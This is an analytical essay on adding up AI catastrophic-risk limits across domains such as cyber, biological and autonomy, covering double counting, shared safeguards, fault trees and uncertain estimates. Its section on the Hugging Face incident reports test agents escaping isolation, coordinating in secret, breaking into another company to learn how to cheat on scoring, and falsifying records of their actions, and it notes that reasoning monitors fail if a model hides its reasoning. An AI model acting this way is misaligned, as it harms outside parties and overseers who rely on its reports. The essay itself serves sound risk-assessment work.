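One remedy is to add expected deaths instead of probabilities, multiplying the number of deaths in each possible event by its probability. The cyberattack then contributes one expected death a year and the pandemic 100,000. If a developer cuts the chance of the cyberattack from 0.001 to 0.0005 but lets the chance of the pandemic rise from 0.001 to 0.0015, the sum of the probabilities stays at 0.002, while expected deaths rise by almost 50,000 a year.

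Expected deaths are also easier to add. If each death counts toward only one domain, the expected total is exactly the sum of the domains' expected deaths, whether or not the domains are independent.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk in this way, as the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's harm times its probability. They propose a monitor for AI systems in use that divides the total among a system's datasets, hardware and models. These are sources of risk inside the system rather than hazard domains, but the budget works similarly. Banerjee and Raju describe the division as a practical approximation. They don't claim that the three parts are independent, and they assign the effects of interactions to one part or another by convention. Their monitor can't observe expected harm directly, so it infers risk from how the AI system behaves. Expected harms are therefore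 simple to add up, but somebody still has to estimate the probabilities and the harm.

Probability estimates for extreme scenarios can be the weakest part of an expected-death calculation. A one in a million annual chance of 100 million deaths contributes 100 expected deaths a year, the same as a 0.001 annual chance of 100,000 deaths. If experts disagree about whether the first probability is one in a million or one in 100,000, their estimates of its contribution differ tenfold. An expected-death limit can therefore become, in effect, a limit on whichever extreme scenario is hardest to estimate. Under a probability limit, the same disagreement would change the total by less than 0.00001.

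It also treats a certain loss of 100 lives every year as equal to that one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million, which many people would reject. Instead of choosing a single number, regulators can set limits at several levels of severity, for example a probability of 0.001 a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people and 0.00001 for events that kill at least a million. They would then need to add up the probabilities across domains separately for each level. Koessler and colleagues note that limits with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem to be much more common than limits with only one.

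### Harms below the severity floor

The upper bound on the total holds when the limit applies to single events, because any catastrophe must fall in at least one domain. It fails when the limit applies to all the deaths in a year. Suppose the floor is 1,000 deaths a year, and AI-related incidents in each of four domains are certain to kill 300 people annually. No domain reaches the floor, so the probability of a catastrophe is zero in each domain, and the four probabilities add up to zero. Yet the total is 1,200 deaths, which exceeds the floor every year.

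Uncertain harms can combine in the same way. Suppose each of the four domains has an independent 10% chance per year of one event that kills 600 people. No single domain can reach 1,000 deaths, but two events in the same year would kill 1,200, and the chance of at least two is 5.2% a year. A company with a separate limit for each domain could still report that it had met all four, with no measurable risk of 1,000 deaths in any of them.

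Lowering the floor for each of the four domains to 250 deaths makes the sum of their chances a valid upper bound on the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in total. If the domains together cause at least 1,000 deaths, at least one of them must cause 250 or more. In the example, the sum is 40%, a valid but very cautious bound, since the true chance is 5.2%. Adding the domains' expected deaths instead gives 240 a year and needs no floor, so it also counts smaller events.

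Regulators may have good reasons to leave many small accidents to other rules, such as product safety law, which is arguably better suited to them than a limit on catastrophe. But if a limit refers to "1,000 deaths in a year" without saying whether the deaths must come from one event, developers can't use separate domain assessments to show that they comply with it.

### Ceilings and actual risk

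All the totals above assume that every domain is at its limit, but the real risks may be much lower. If the actual risk is 0.0002 a year in each of four domains, the total can't exceed 0.0008, even though the limits permit 0.004. Developers sometimes hold back for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has paused some internal training and held back GPT‑6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. On this view, adding up the limits assumes that every developer uses its entire allowance in every domain, which is improbable.

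This is correct as a point about forecasting. The 0.004 figure is the yearly risk the limits allow, not the likely risk from what developers are doing. If every domain is below its limit, the total could be anywhere between zero and 0.004, so the lower end of the range isn't a forecast either.

Limits are meant to assure the public, and four limits of 0.001 can guarantee only that the total risk is no more than 0.004. Any stronger assurance depends on decisions that the developer is free to change. With the same limits in place, OpenAI could hold back one model and release the next, or face a competitor that holds back nothing.

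The objection also weakens the case for keeping the limits where they are. If the risk in each domain really is about 0.0002, a regulator could lower each limit to 0.00025, which would cap the total at 0.001 and require nothing new of the developer. A developer that says the lower limits would get in its way presumably expects to need the extra room. It might have a fair reason, such as a temporary rise in cyber risk while risk in the other three domains stays low. That would support letting the domains share one total limit, but it doesn't make a permitted total of 0.004 more acceptable.

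Keeping estimated risk below a limit does not guarantee that actual risk stays below it. Koessler and colleagues point out that limits give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that this is easier because the risks are so uncertain. If a developer reports a risk of 0.001 in each of four domains but the true figure is twice as high, it meets every limit while the total risk may be as high as 0.008.

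## Overlapping pathways and double counting

The sum of the domain risks is an upper bound on the total risk only if assessors count each pathway in at least one domain. Pathways that cross domains are the easiest to miscount. For example, thieves might use an AI model to hack into a developer's network and copy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a more capable model, then use the stolen model months later to plan a biological attack. The engineers who assess cyber risk and the biologists who assess biological risk could each reasonably include this attack or leave it to the other team.

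If both teams include it, the total is too high. If each leaves it to the other, the total is too low. The teams can also make a mistake about safeguards: both may rely on the same filter or monitor as if each had its own, and then nobody notices that a single failure would expose both domains. (The figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

### Counting each event once

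Suppose the biologists estimate a yearly risk of 0.001 and the security engineers also estimate 0.001. Each figure includes the same 0.0004 chance that stolen weights lead to a biological attack. A rule called inclusion–exclusion gives the total for two domains:

> P(biological or cyber) = P(biological) + P(cyber) − P(both)

Here that is 0.001 + 0.001 − 0.0004 = 0.0016. In a million such years, each team would list 1,000 catastrophes, but 400 would appear on both lists, leaving 1,600 different ones. (Years with two unrelated catastrophes would change the total by less than one in a million.)

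With three domains, the assessor adds the three risks, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and then adds back the events that belong to all three, because the subtractions removed them completely. Four domains require 15 terms, 11 of them overlaps that no single team is responsible for estimating. Listing pathways instead of domains is usually easier. The example has three groups: biological catastrophes without a theft (0.0006), cyber catastrophes without a biological attack (0.0006), and the stolen-weights attack (0.0004). These don't overlap, so the assessor can add them.

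Double counting can lead a developer to spend money on the wrong safeguard, even though overstating the total risk errs on the side of caution. For example, better protection of the weights might eliminate the theft pathway and cut the true total by 0.0004, while a better biological filter might cut it by 0.0005. If two teams both count the theft, protecting the weights appears to cut the total by 0.0008, and the developer chooses the less effective measure.

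### Rules for assigning a pathway

A regulator can prevent double counting by assigning every pathway to exactly one domain. It can do so in at least three ways, which treat the stolen-weights attack differently.

The attack counts as cyber under a first-cause rule, because it began with a break-in, and as biological under a final-harm rule, because people died of a disease. Under a decisive-capability rule, the assessor identifies which AI-supplied ability the attackers could least easily have replaced. If skilled hackers could have stolen the weights unaided, that ability is the biological knowledge, and the attack counts as biological. If they needed a model's help to break in, the attack depended on both abilities, and the regulator has to add a tie-break rule.

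| Illustrative case: who counts the stolen-weights attack | Biological risk | Cyber risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Cyber team (first cause) | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| Biological team (final harm) | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| Biological team (decisive capability, if hackers could have managed without AI) | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| Neither team | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |

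Any of these rules gives the correct total as long as everyone applies the same one. But the choice of rule can decide whether a developer meets the domain limits. If the limits are 0.0007 for biological risk and 0.0011 for cyber risk, this developer meets both under the first-cause rule but exceeds the biological limit under the final-harm rule. A regulator should therefore choose the rule before setting the limits, and shouldn't leave the choice to developers.

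The first-cause rule directs attention to the point where prevention does the most good, since stopping the theft also stops everything the thieves might do afterwards. But causes can be traced back indefinitely, from the break-in to a flaw in the network, then to an engineer's mistake, and then to the decision to train the model. A regulator would have to specify where a pathway starts, for instance at the first unauthorised access to a model.

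Final harm is easier to establish, and it fits a severity floor, which is also defined by harm. But a rule based on final harm fails for autonomy, because a model outside human control has no distinctive way of killing people. Its victims would die of a disease, a gas or the collapse of a power grid, so the rule would assign nearly all of them to other domains. The autonomy limit would then appear easy to meet, no matter how dangerous such models became.

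The decisive-capability rule suits developers, who already test models for particular abilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats capabilities as hazards partly because developers assess them, and acknowledges that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is somewhat subjective. In the stolen-weights attack, the hacking ability could be classed as a hazard or as another source of risk.

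Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether a human or an AI system caused it, and whether it involved one AI agent or several. An assessor could use such descriptions alongside an assignment rule. The attack would count once in the total, but its record would list both hacking and biology, so both teams would know to look at it.

An assignment rule doesn't guarantee that anyone applies it. In the last row of the table, the two teams have missed a quarter of the true risk, even though each team's report would look complete. The regulator could close that gap by making one person or team responsible for every pathway that nobody else has claimed.

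### When domains share a safeguard

A developer that counts every event once can still misjudge how likely two catastrophes are to happen together. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attempt is 0.01 in the biological domain and 0.01 in the chemical domain, and neither attempt makes the other more likely. If each domain's safeguard fails with probability 0.01, the yearly risk of catastrophe in each domain is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

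If each domain has its own safeguard and the two fail independently, catastrophes in both domains require two attempts and two failures. If each of these four events has a probability of 0.01, the chance of both catastrophes is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million a year. If one safeguard protects both domains, two attempts and one failure are enough, and the chance rises to 0.01³, or one in a million a year.

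| Illustrative yearly probability | Separate safeguards | Shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in each domain | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| At least one catastrophe | 0.00019999 | 0.000199 |
| Both catastrophes | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 |

The sum is the same in both columns, even though a double catastrophe is a hundred times more likely with the shared safeguard. An aggregate limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe doesn't help either. The shared safeguard does very slightly better on that measure, because more of the failures fall in the same year. To control the risk of a double catastrophe, a regulator needs an additional limit, either on deaths over the whole year or on the chance that several domains fail together.

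The example assumes a common cause of failure that lasts, such as a trick that defeats the filter on every subject until the developer fixes it. A filter that misses one dangerous request by chance may well catch the next. If such a trick becomes public, attempts may become more frequent. If the probability of an attempt in each domain rises from 0.01 to 0.1 whenever the safeguard has failed, the risk in each domain is ten times higher, and the chance of both catastrophes rises to one in 10,000.

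A shared safeguard may still be the better choice. If a developer must choose between two separate safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01 and one shared safeguard that fails with probability 0.001, the shared one cuts the risk in each domain to a tenth. The chance of both catastrophes would be one in 10 million, ten times as high as with separate safeguards. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the developer should be aware of it.

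Wrongly assuming that safeguards within a single domain fail independently is worse, because it makes the domain estimate itself wrong. Two filters that each miss one attack in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if they fail independently. If they share a weakness, such as the same training data, they could miss as many as one in 100, making the true risk up to a hundred times the estimate. OpenAI describes its protections as defence in depth, a series of layers from research to public release, but readers can't infer much about the risk from the number of layers without some evidence that they don't fail for the same reason.

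### Fault trees and common-cause analysis

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in 1975, when a worker's candle started a fire among the electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems at once, including some meant to back each other up. Engineers now use common-cause analysis to look systematically for anything that could defeat several protections together, such as a fire, a flood, a shared power supply or the same maintenance error repeated on every pump.

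Engineers usually use it with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and traces it back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They join failures with an "and" if the accident requires all of them, or with an "or" if any one would be enough. Campos and colleagues note that nuclear plants and aviation combine fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial failure and follow its possible consequences. This combination is called probabilistic risk assessment.

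The method corrects false independence by giving each failure one name wherever it appears. If A and B are the two attempts and S is the failure of the shared safeguard, a biological catastrophe requires A and S, and a chemical catastrophe requires B and S. Both together require only A, B and S, because S is the same event in each, so their joint probability is 0.01³. An analyst who gave the safeguard's failure two different names would count it twice and get 0.01⁴.

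Most real safeguards are partly shared. In the beta-factor model, a common simplification, engineers estimate what fraction of a component's failures would also affect its backup. If one failure in ten is shared, two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01 fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108. The chance of both catastrophes is then about one in 9 million, nearly eleven times the figure for fully independent safeguards. Shared failures account for most of that chance, even though they make up only a tenth of each safeguard's failures.

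An event tree is more useful for the stolen weights. It would begin with the theft, at perhaps 0.002 a year, and branch according to what the thieves do next. If one theft in five leads to a catastrophic biological attack, that branch has a probability of 0.0004 a year. Other branches would lead to chemical attacks or cyberattacks. With every branch on one diagram, a developer can work out how much protecting the weights better would reduce the total risk, which no single team could do from its own list.

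Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. Campos and colleagues want developers to break each scenario into discrete, measurable steps, such as a criminal group using a language model to find flaws in software, and then estimate the likelihood and severity of the outcome. They suggest focusing on the most severe and probable scenarios. That is sensible for a small team, but it might overlook a shared failure that contributes a little to many scenarios. Chin maps pathways as flowcharts for six risks, including CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. The flowcharts are deliberately qualitative, so they can help an assessor identify a step that several pathways share, but not calculate how much it adds to the total risk.

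A more basic doubt about fault trees is that attackers and some AI agents search for ways around safeguards, which mechanical parts such as pumps don't do. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. For such cases, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how a system is controlled and how its parts interact, as well as how each part might break. Campos and colleagues also recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside the known categories, and revising the risk model if testers find any.

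A fault tree is only as good as its list of causes, and its probabilities are uncertain. But a developer can get much of the benefit without probabilities by listing the safeguards each domain relies on and checking which appear more than once.

### Autonomy as a domain and an amplifier

Autonomy is especially easy to count twice. It is a hazard domain of its own because a model acting outside human control could cause a catastrophe directly. A model that can work for long periods without supervision is also more useful to a hacker or a terrorist, so autonomy raises the risk in other domains too.

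Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by the start of the year in question, models will be able to work unsupervised for weeks. If they can't, the cyber risk is 0.0004 and the biological risk is 0.0002. If they can, these rise to 0.0012 and 0.0004. The unconditional risks are:

> Cyber: 0.7 × 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0012 = 0.00064
>
> Biological: 0.7 × 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.00026

Greater autonomy therefore adds 0.0003 to the combined risk in these two domains. If catastrophes specific to autonomy add another 0.0001, the total is 0.001. If the autonomy team also counted the 0.0003, the sum would be 0.0013. If instead the cyber and biological teams left the effects of autonomy to the autonomy team, and that team counted only catastrophes specific to autonomy, the sum would be 0.0007.

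The simplest solution is to count autonomy's amplifying effect in the domains it amplifies and to reserve the autonomy domain for catastrophes that fit in no other domain. All the teams must then assume the same 30% figure. Autonomy is also a common cause, since it raises the risk in both of the other domains in any year it arrives.

Automated AI research also amplifies the other risks, as Anthropic recognises in its policy, but more slowly, because it does so by leading to more capable models. It could make models harder to supervise too, which is one reason OpenAI gives for tracking self-improvement. A yearly assessment can include the increase in the other risks only if the domain teams forecast what the coming year's models will be able to do, instead of testing the current ones.

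A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows what can happen when an amplifier has no threshold of its own. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that critics accused the company in February of skipping a required safeguard. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, and the critics said this called for protection against misaligned behaviour during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

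OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that is skilled at hacking but can't work alone still needs a human operator. But OpenAI studied long-range autonomy without formally tracking it, so whether the safeguard applied depended on an ability for which the framework had no threshold. In July, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that OpenAI could no longer use this argument, because its models had worked on their own for days while attacking another company.

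### The Hugging Face incident

The attack Johnson meant happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

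Some of the best evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general account.

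The Hugging Face incident could be classed as a cyber event or an autonomy event. Its final harm was cyber, since agents broke into Hugging Face's computers and copied private data. Its first cause looks more like autonomy, since nobody had told the agents to attack the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to agents that kept working on apparently impossible tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. One could also place the first cause in OpenAI's security, because its usual safeguards weren't running.

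The decisive-capability rule doesn't settle the matter, because hacking skill and independent cooperation both seem to have been necessary. The agents could not have broken in without advanced hacking skills. METR believes that by cooperating they also reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, and the attack grew out of that joint work.

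The Hugging Face intrusion is best classed as both a security failure and an alignment failure, and a total should count it once. OpenAI's technical report treats it as both, with one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, meaning the effort to make models act as their developers intend. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) summarises the company as concluding that the failure was one of alignment as much as security. If the harm had been large enough, the incident would have fit California's definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and as a model evading its developer's control.

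Anyone using past incidents to estimate yearly risk would also have to decide how many incidents to count here. From July 13 to 19, agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems and gained control of part of them. METR's investigation didn't cover that period. Because this chain of events involved two victims and two domains, a careless tally could count it as four incidents.

The weeks before the attack give an example of a danger that no single team fully addressed. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders handling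 the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI doesn't blame the division between security and alignment for this, and poor communication may be enough to explain it. Still, the responders had fixed a security fault without asking what the agents' behaviour revealed about the risk of losing control.

The failures also had a common cause. Isolation from other agents and isolation from the internet were nominally separate barriers, but both depended on that same internal service, which agents used to get past them. OpenAI now says companies should protect each security objective with several independent controls. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that people may miss if they assess each weakness separately.

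The remedies also cross domains. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put on hold a significant amount of research related to its Astra model and cybersecurity until it met a tougher security standard. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards to the incident and to Astra's expected abilities.

One of the new safeguards is automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI requires whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring therefore protects against both cyberattacks and loss of control, and a model that learned to hide its reasoning could defeat it in both domains. METR found no sign that agents were trying to hide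 their reasoning, although about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small-scale falsifications of the agents' recorded actions. A fault tree should list a failure of this monitoring under the same name in both the cyber and autonomy branches.

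## Adding estimates of unequal quality

Once assessors have counted every pathway exactly once, they still have to attach a probability to each. The evidence for doing so is much better in some hazard domains than in others. Companies and police forces record huge numbers of cyberattacks every year, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. When a regulator adds estimates from both domains, the total may depend almost entirely on the weaker one. (As before, figures without a named source are illustrative.)

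### Estimating cyber risk

Some of the most detailed estimates come from SaferAI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

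Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, their attempts by 25%, the success rate by 40% and the damage by 10%, the expected loss rises to $231 million. Because the quantities multiply, modest errors in each can also produce a large error in the result.

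The researchers estimate the chance that an attack succeeds by breaking it into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and assuming that the attack fails if any step fails. They start from a pre-AI baseline and ask how this chance and the other quantities would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that can solve a given test task. The tasks come from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

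This last stage depends on judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made about 50 estimates, all with a lowest and highest plausible value, and the experts then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model answer as five fictional experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a value for each quantity from an expert's range and multiplied the values. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

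In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two it fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Human experts also assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the overall increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also assessed AI as it was nearly a year before OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical.

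These models estimate expected loss in dollars, so even with better inputs they wouldn't supply the number that an aggregate limit requires. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 50 thefts of $2 million each, none of them a catastrophe, or from a one in ten chance each year of a single $1 billion attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that rare, extreme losses would need separate modelling. They also had to define their nine scenarios narrowly, so the scenarios together can't show how total cyber risk would change.

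*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends building such models as Bayesian networks, as SaferAI does. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. The probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it, so new evidence about one variable also changes the probabilities for others.

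Their case study is phishing. The diagram links features of the attack, such as the AI model's command of language, and defences, such as email filters, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. Their evidence includes an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on automated, personally targeted emails. Emails by human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing emails got 12%. Suppose a filter lets through one malicious email in ten, and AI writes half of them. The chance that a recipient clicks on any given malicious email is 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12), or 3.3%. If AI's share rises to 80%, the chance becomes 4.6%.

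Jackson and colleagues present their network as an illustration and don't calculate an overall risk from it. They conclude that there is no standard method yet for turning test results into probabilities, even though they think there is more data on cyber risk than on other AI risks. Many steps also separate an employee opening an email from a catastrophe, and each would need its own probabilities.

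### Biological attacks and loss of control

Estimates for biological attacks are closer to the form a limit requires, which is a yearly probability of more than a stated number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

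The increase of 1.2 percentage points is twelve times a domain limit of one in 1,000 a year. But the higher figure is conditional on models having those abilities, so a regulator would also need the probability that they will.

In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti builds a simple model of lone attackers from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. He supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

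These results are similar, although one covers every human-caused epidemic above a minimum size and the other covers only those started by individuals. Both rely on opinions about events with very few precedents, so their similarity is weak evidence that either is right. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that researchers more often run uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because reliable estimates are lacking. Such a study measures only one step in a pathway, so researchers still have to use judgement for the others.

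For loss of control, assessors have even less evidence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) calls such scenarios unprecedented by definition and argues that early estimates must rely heavily on experts, as US nuclear regulators do for power plants. But the experts disagree widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers. The self-selected audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question.

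None of these figures is a yearly risk of losing control, since the 2023 question specified no time period and covered every way AI might cause such an outcome. The gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% still matters to anyone who wants a total. A minority of respondents gave very high figures, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

### How the weakest estimate dominates

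Suppose the median estimate of the risk in each of two domains is 1 in 100,000 a year, meaning that assessors think the true risk is as likely to be above that figure as below it. In the well-studied domain, the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, meaning that they see a 5% chance that the risk is higher still. In the poorly understood domain, the 95th percentile is 100 times the median.

Assume also that the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice when an estimate might be wrong by some factor in either direction. The spread, σ, and the mean are then:

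> σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645
>
> mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

| Illustrative estimate, per 100,000 per year | Median | 95th percentile | σ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied domain | 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 |
| Poorly understood domain | 1 | 100 | 2.80 | 50 |
| Poorly understood domain after more research | 1 | 25 | 1.96 | 6.8 |

The poorly understood domain alone exceeds an aggregate limit of 1 in 10,000 (10 in 100,000) by a factor of five, even though the two domains have equal medians. A developer that added the medians would get 2 in 100,000 and report that it was well within the limit.

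The mean is the right figure to add, because the chance of a catastrophe is the average of the risk's possible values, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 but think there is a 1% chance that it is 5 in 100. The overall chance of a catastrophe that year is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 51 in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the risk is 5 in 100.

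SaferAI's results are similarly skewed. In the ransomware scenario, the mean of the human experts' distribution was above its 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues also found that the human experts' distributions had heavier tails for more capable AI, so the most skewed estimates may be those for the systems that matter most.

In the lognormal example, halving the risk in the well-studied domain would lower the total only from 53 to about 52 in 100,000. Research that lowered the other domain's 95th percentile from 100 to 25 times the median would reduce the total to 9.4, just within the limit, even though the AI systems had not changed. If the research is sound, the lower total is correct, because the original total included a serious possibility that the research has shown to be much less likely.

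The mean of 50 in 100,000 depends heavily on the curve's upper tail. About half of it comes from risks above 2.5% a year, which the curve gives a probability of roughly one in 400. The experts gave no information about that part of the curve, since they supplied only a median and a 95th percentile. An analyst who assumed that the risk can't exceed 1% a year would get a mean of about 25 in 100,000 from the same two answers.

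### Adding cautious estimates

A regulator might prefer to ask each team for a cautious estimate, such as its 95th percentile, and add those together. Suppose four teams each have a best estimate of 20 in 100,000 and a cautious estimate of 30. The cautious estimates add up to 120, which is 40 above the combined best estimate of 80.

If the teams' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, that margin is twice as large as it should be. One team's overestimate will often offset another's underestimate, and the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

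> √(10² + 10² + 10² + 10²) = 20

The 95th percentile of the total is therefore 100, not 120. A developer could fail a limit of 110 solely because of how the regulator added the figures. With nine teams, the margin would be three times too large.

But if the errors always move together, the margin of 40 is correct. Errors in AI risk estimates probably move together to some extent. Four teams will all estimate too low if they rely on the same forecast of next year's models and it is too low, or if they all overrate the same safeguard. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the margin is about 32. Correlated errors don't imply that the catastrophes themselves coincide, because two teams can share a mistaken forecast even if an attack in one domain has no effect on the other.

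When estimates are very skewed, adding cautious figures may not be cautious enough. Suppose two domains like the poorly understood one in the table each have a 95th percentile of 100 in 100,000, and their errors are independent. The cautious figures add up to 200. But there is a 5.8% chance that at least one of the two risks is above 200 by itself, so the 95th percentile of the total must be higher than 200.

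With simulation, the analyst doesn't have to pick one rule for all these cases. The analyst draws a value for each domain, adds the values, and repeats the process, using the same draw wherever domains share an assumption. Murray and colleagues do something similar within each scenario by taking all the values in a draw from one expert. If that expert tends to estimate high, the tendency affects the whole calculation and doesn't average out.

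### How the list of hazards changes the answer

People's estimates can change with how finely a question divides the possibilities. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of deaths in the United States result from various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. When people estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

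Tversky and Koehler explain this by saying that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A more detailed description calls more possibilities to mind, and so has more "support":

> judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Suppose a forecaster gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9. The judged probability of a catastrophe is then 10%. If the question instead lists biological, chemical, cyber and autonomy catastrophes, and the forecaster gives each a support of 0.5, their combined support is 2. The judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

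Professional knowledge doesn't remove the effect. In *Probability Judgement in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), doctors each judged the probability of one of four mutually exclusive outcomes for the same patient. The average probabilities for the four outcomes added up to 164%. Specialists who each estimate the risk in their own domain are in much the same position.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a related bias in which people seem to start by giving every category on a list an equal probability and then adjust too little, so splitting a category raises its total probability. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading decision analysts showed it. Estimates for loss of control may therefore depend more on questionnaire design than estimates for phishing do.

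Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking*, found that naming unlikely examples of a category can lower its judged probability, so more detail doesn't always raise the total. A detailed list can also be more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the separate estimates in Tversky and Koehler's experiment, which added up to 73%, were closer to the truth than the 58% people gave for natural causes as a whole.

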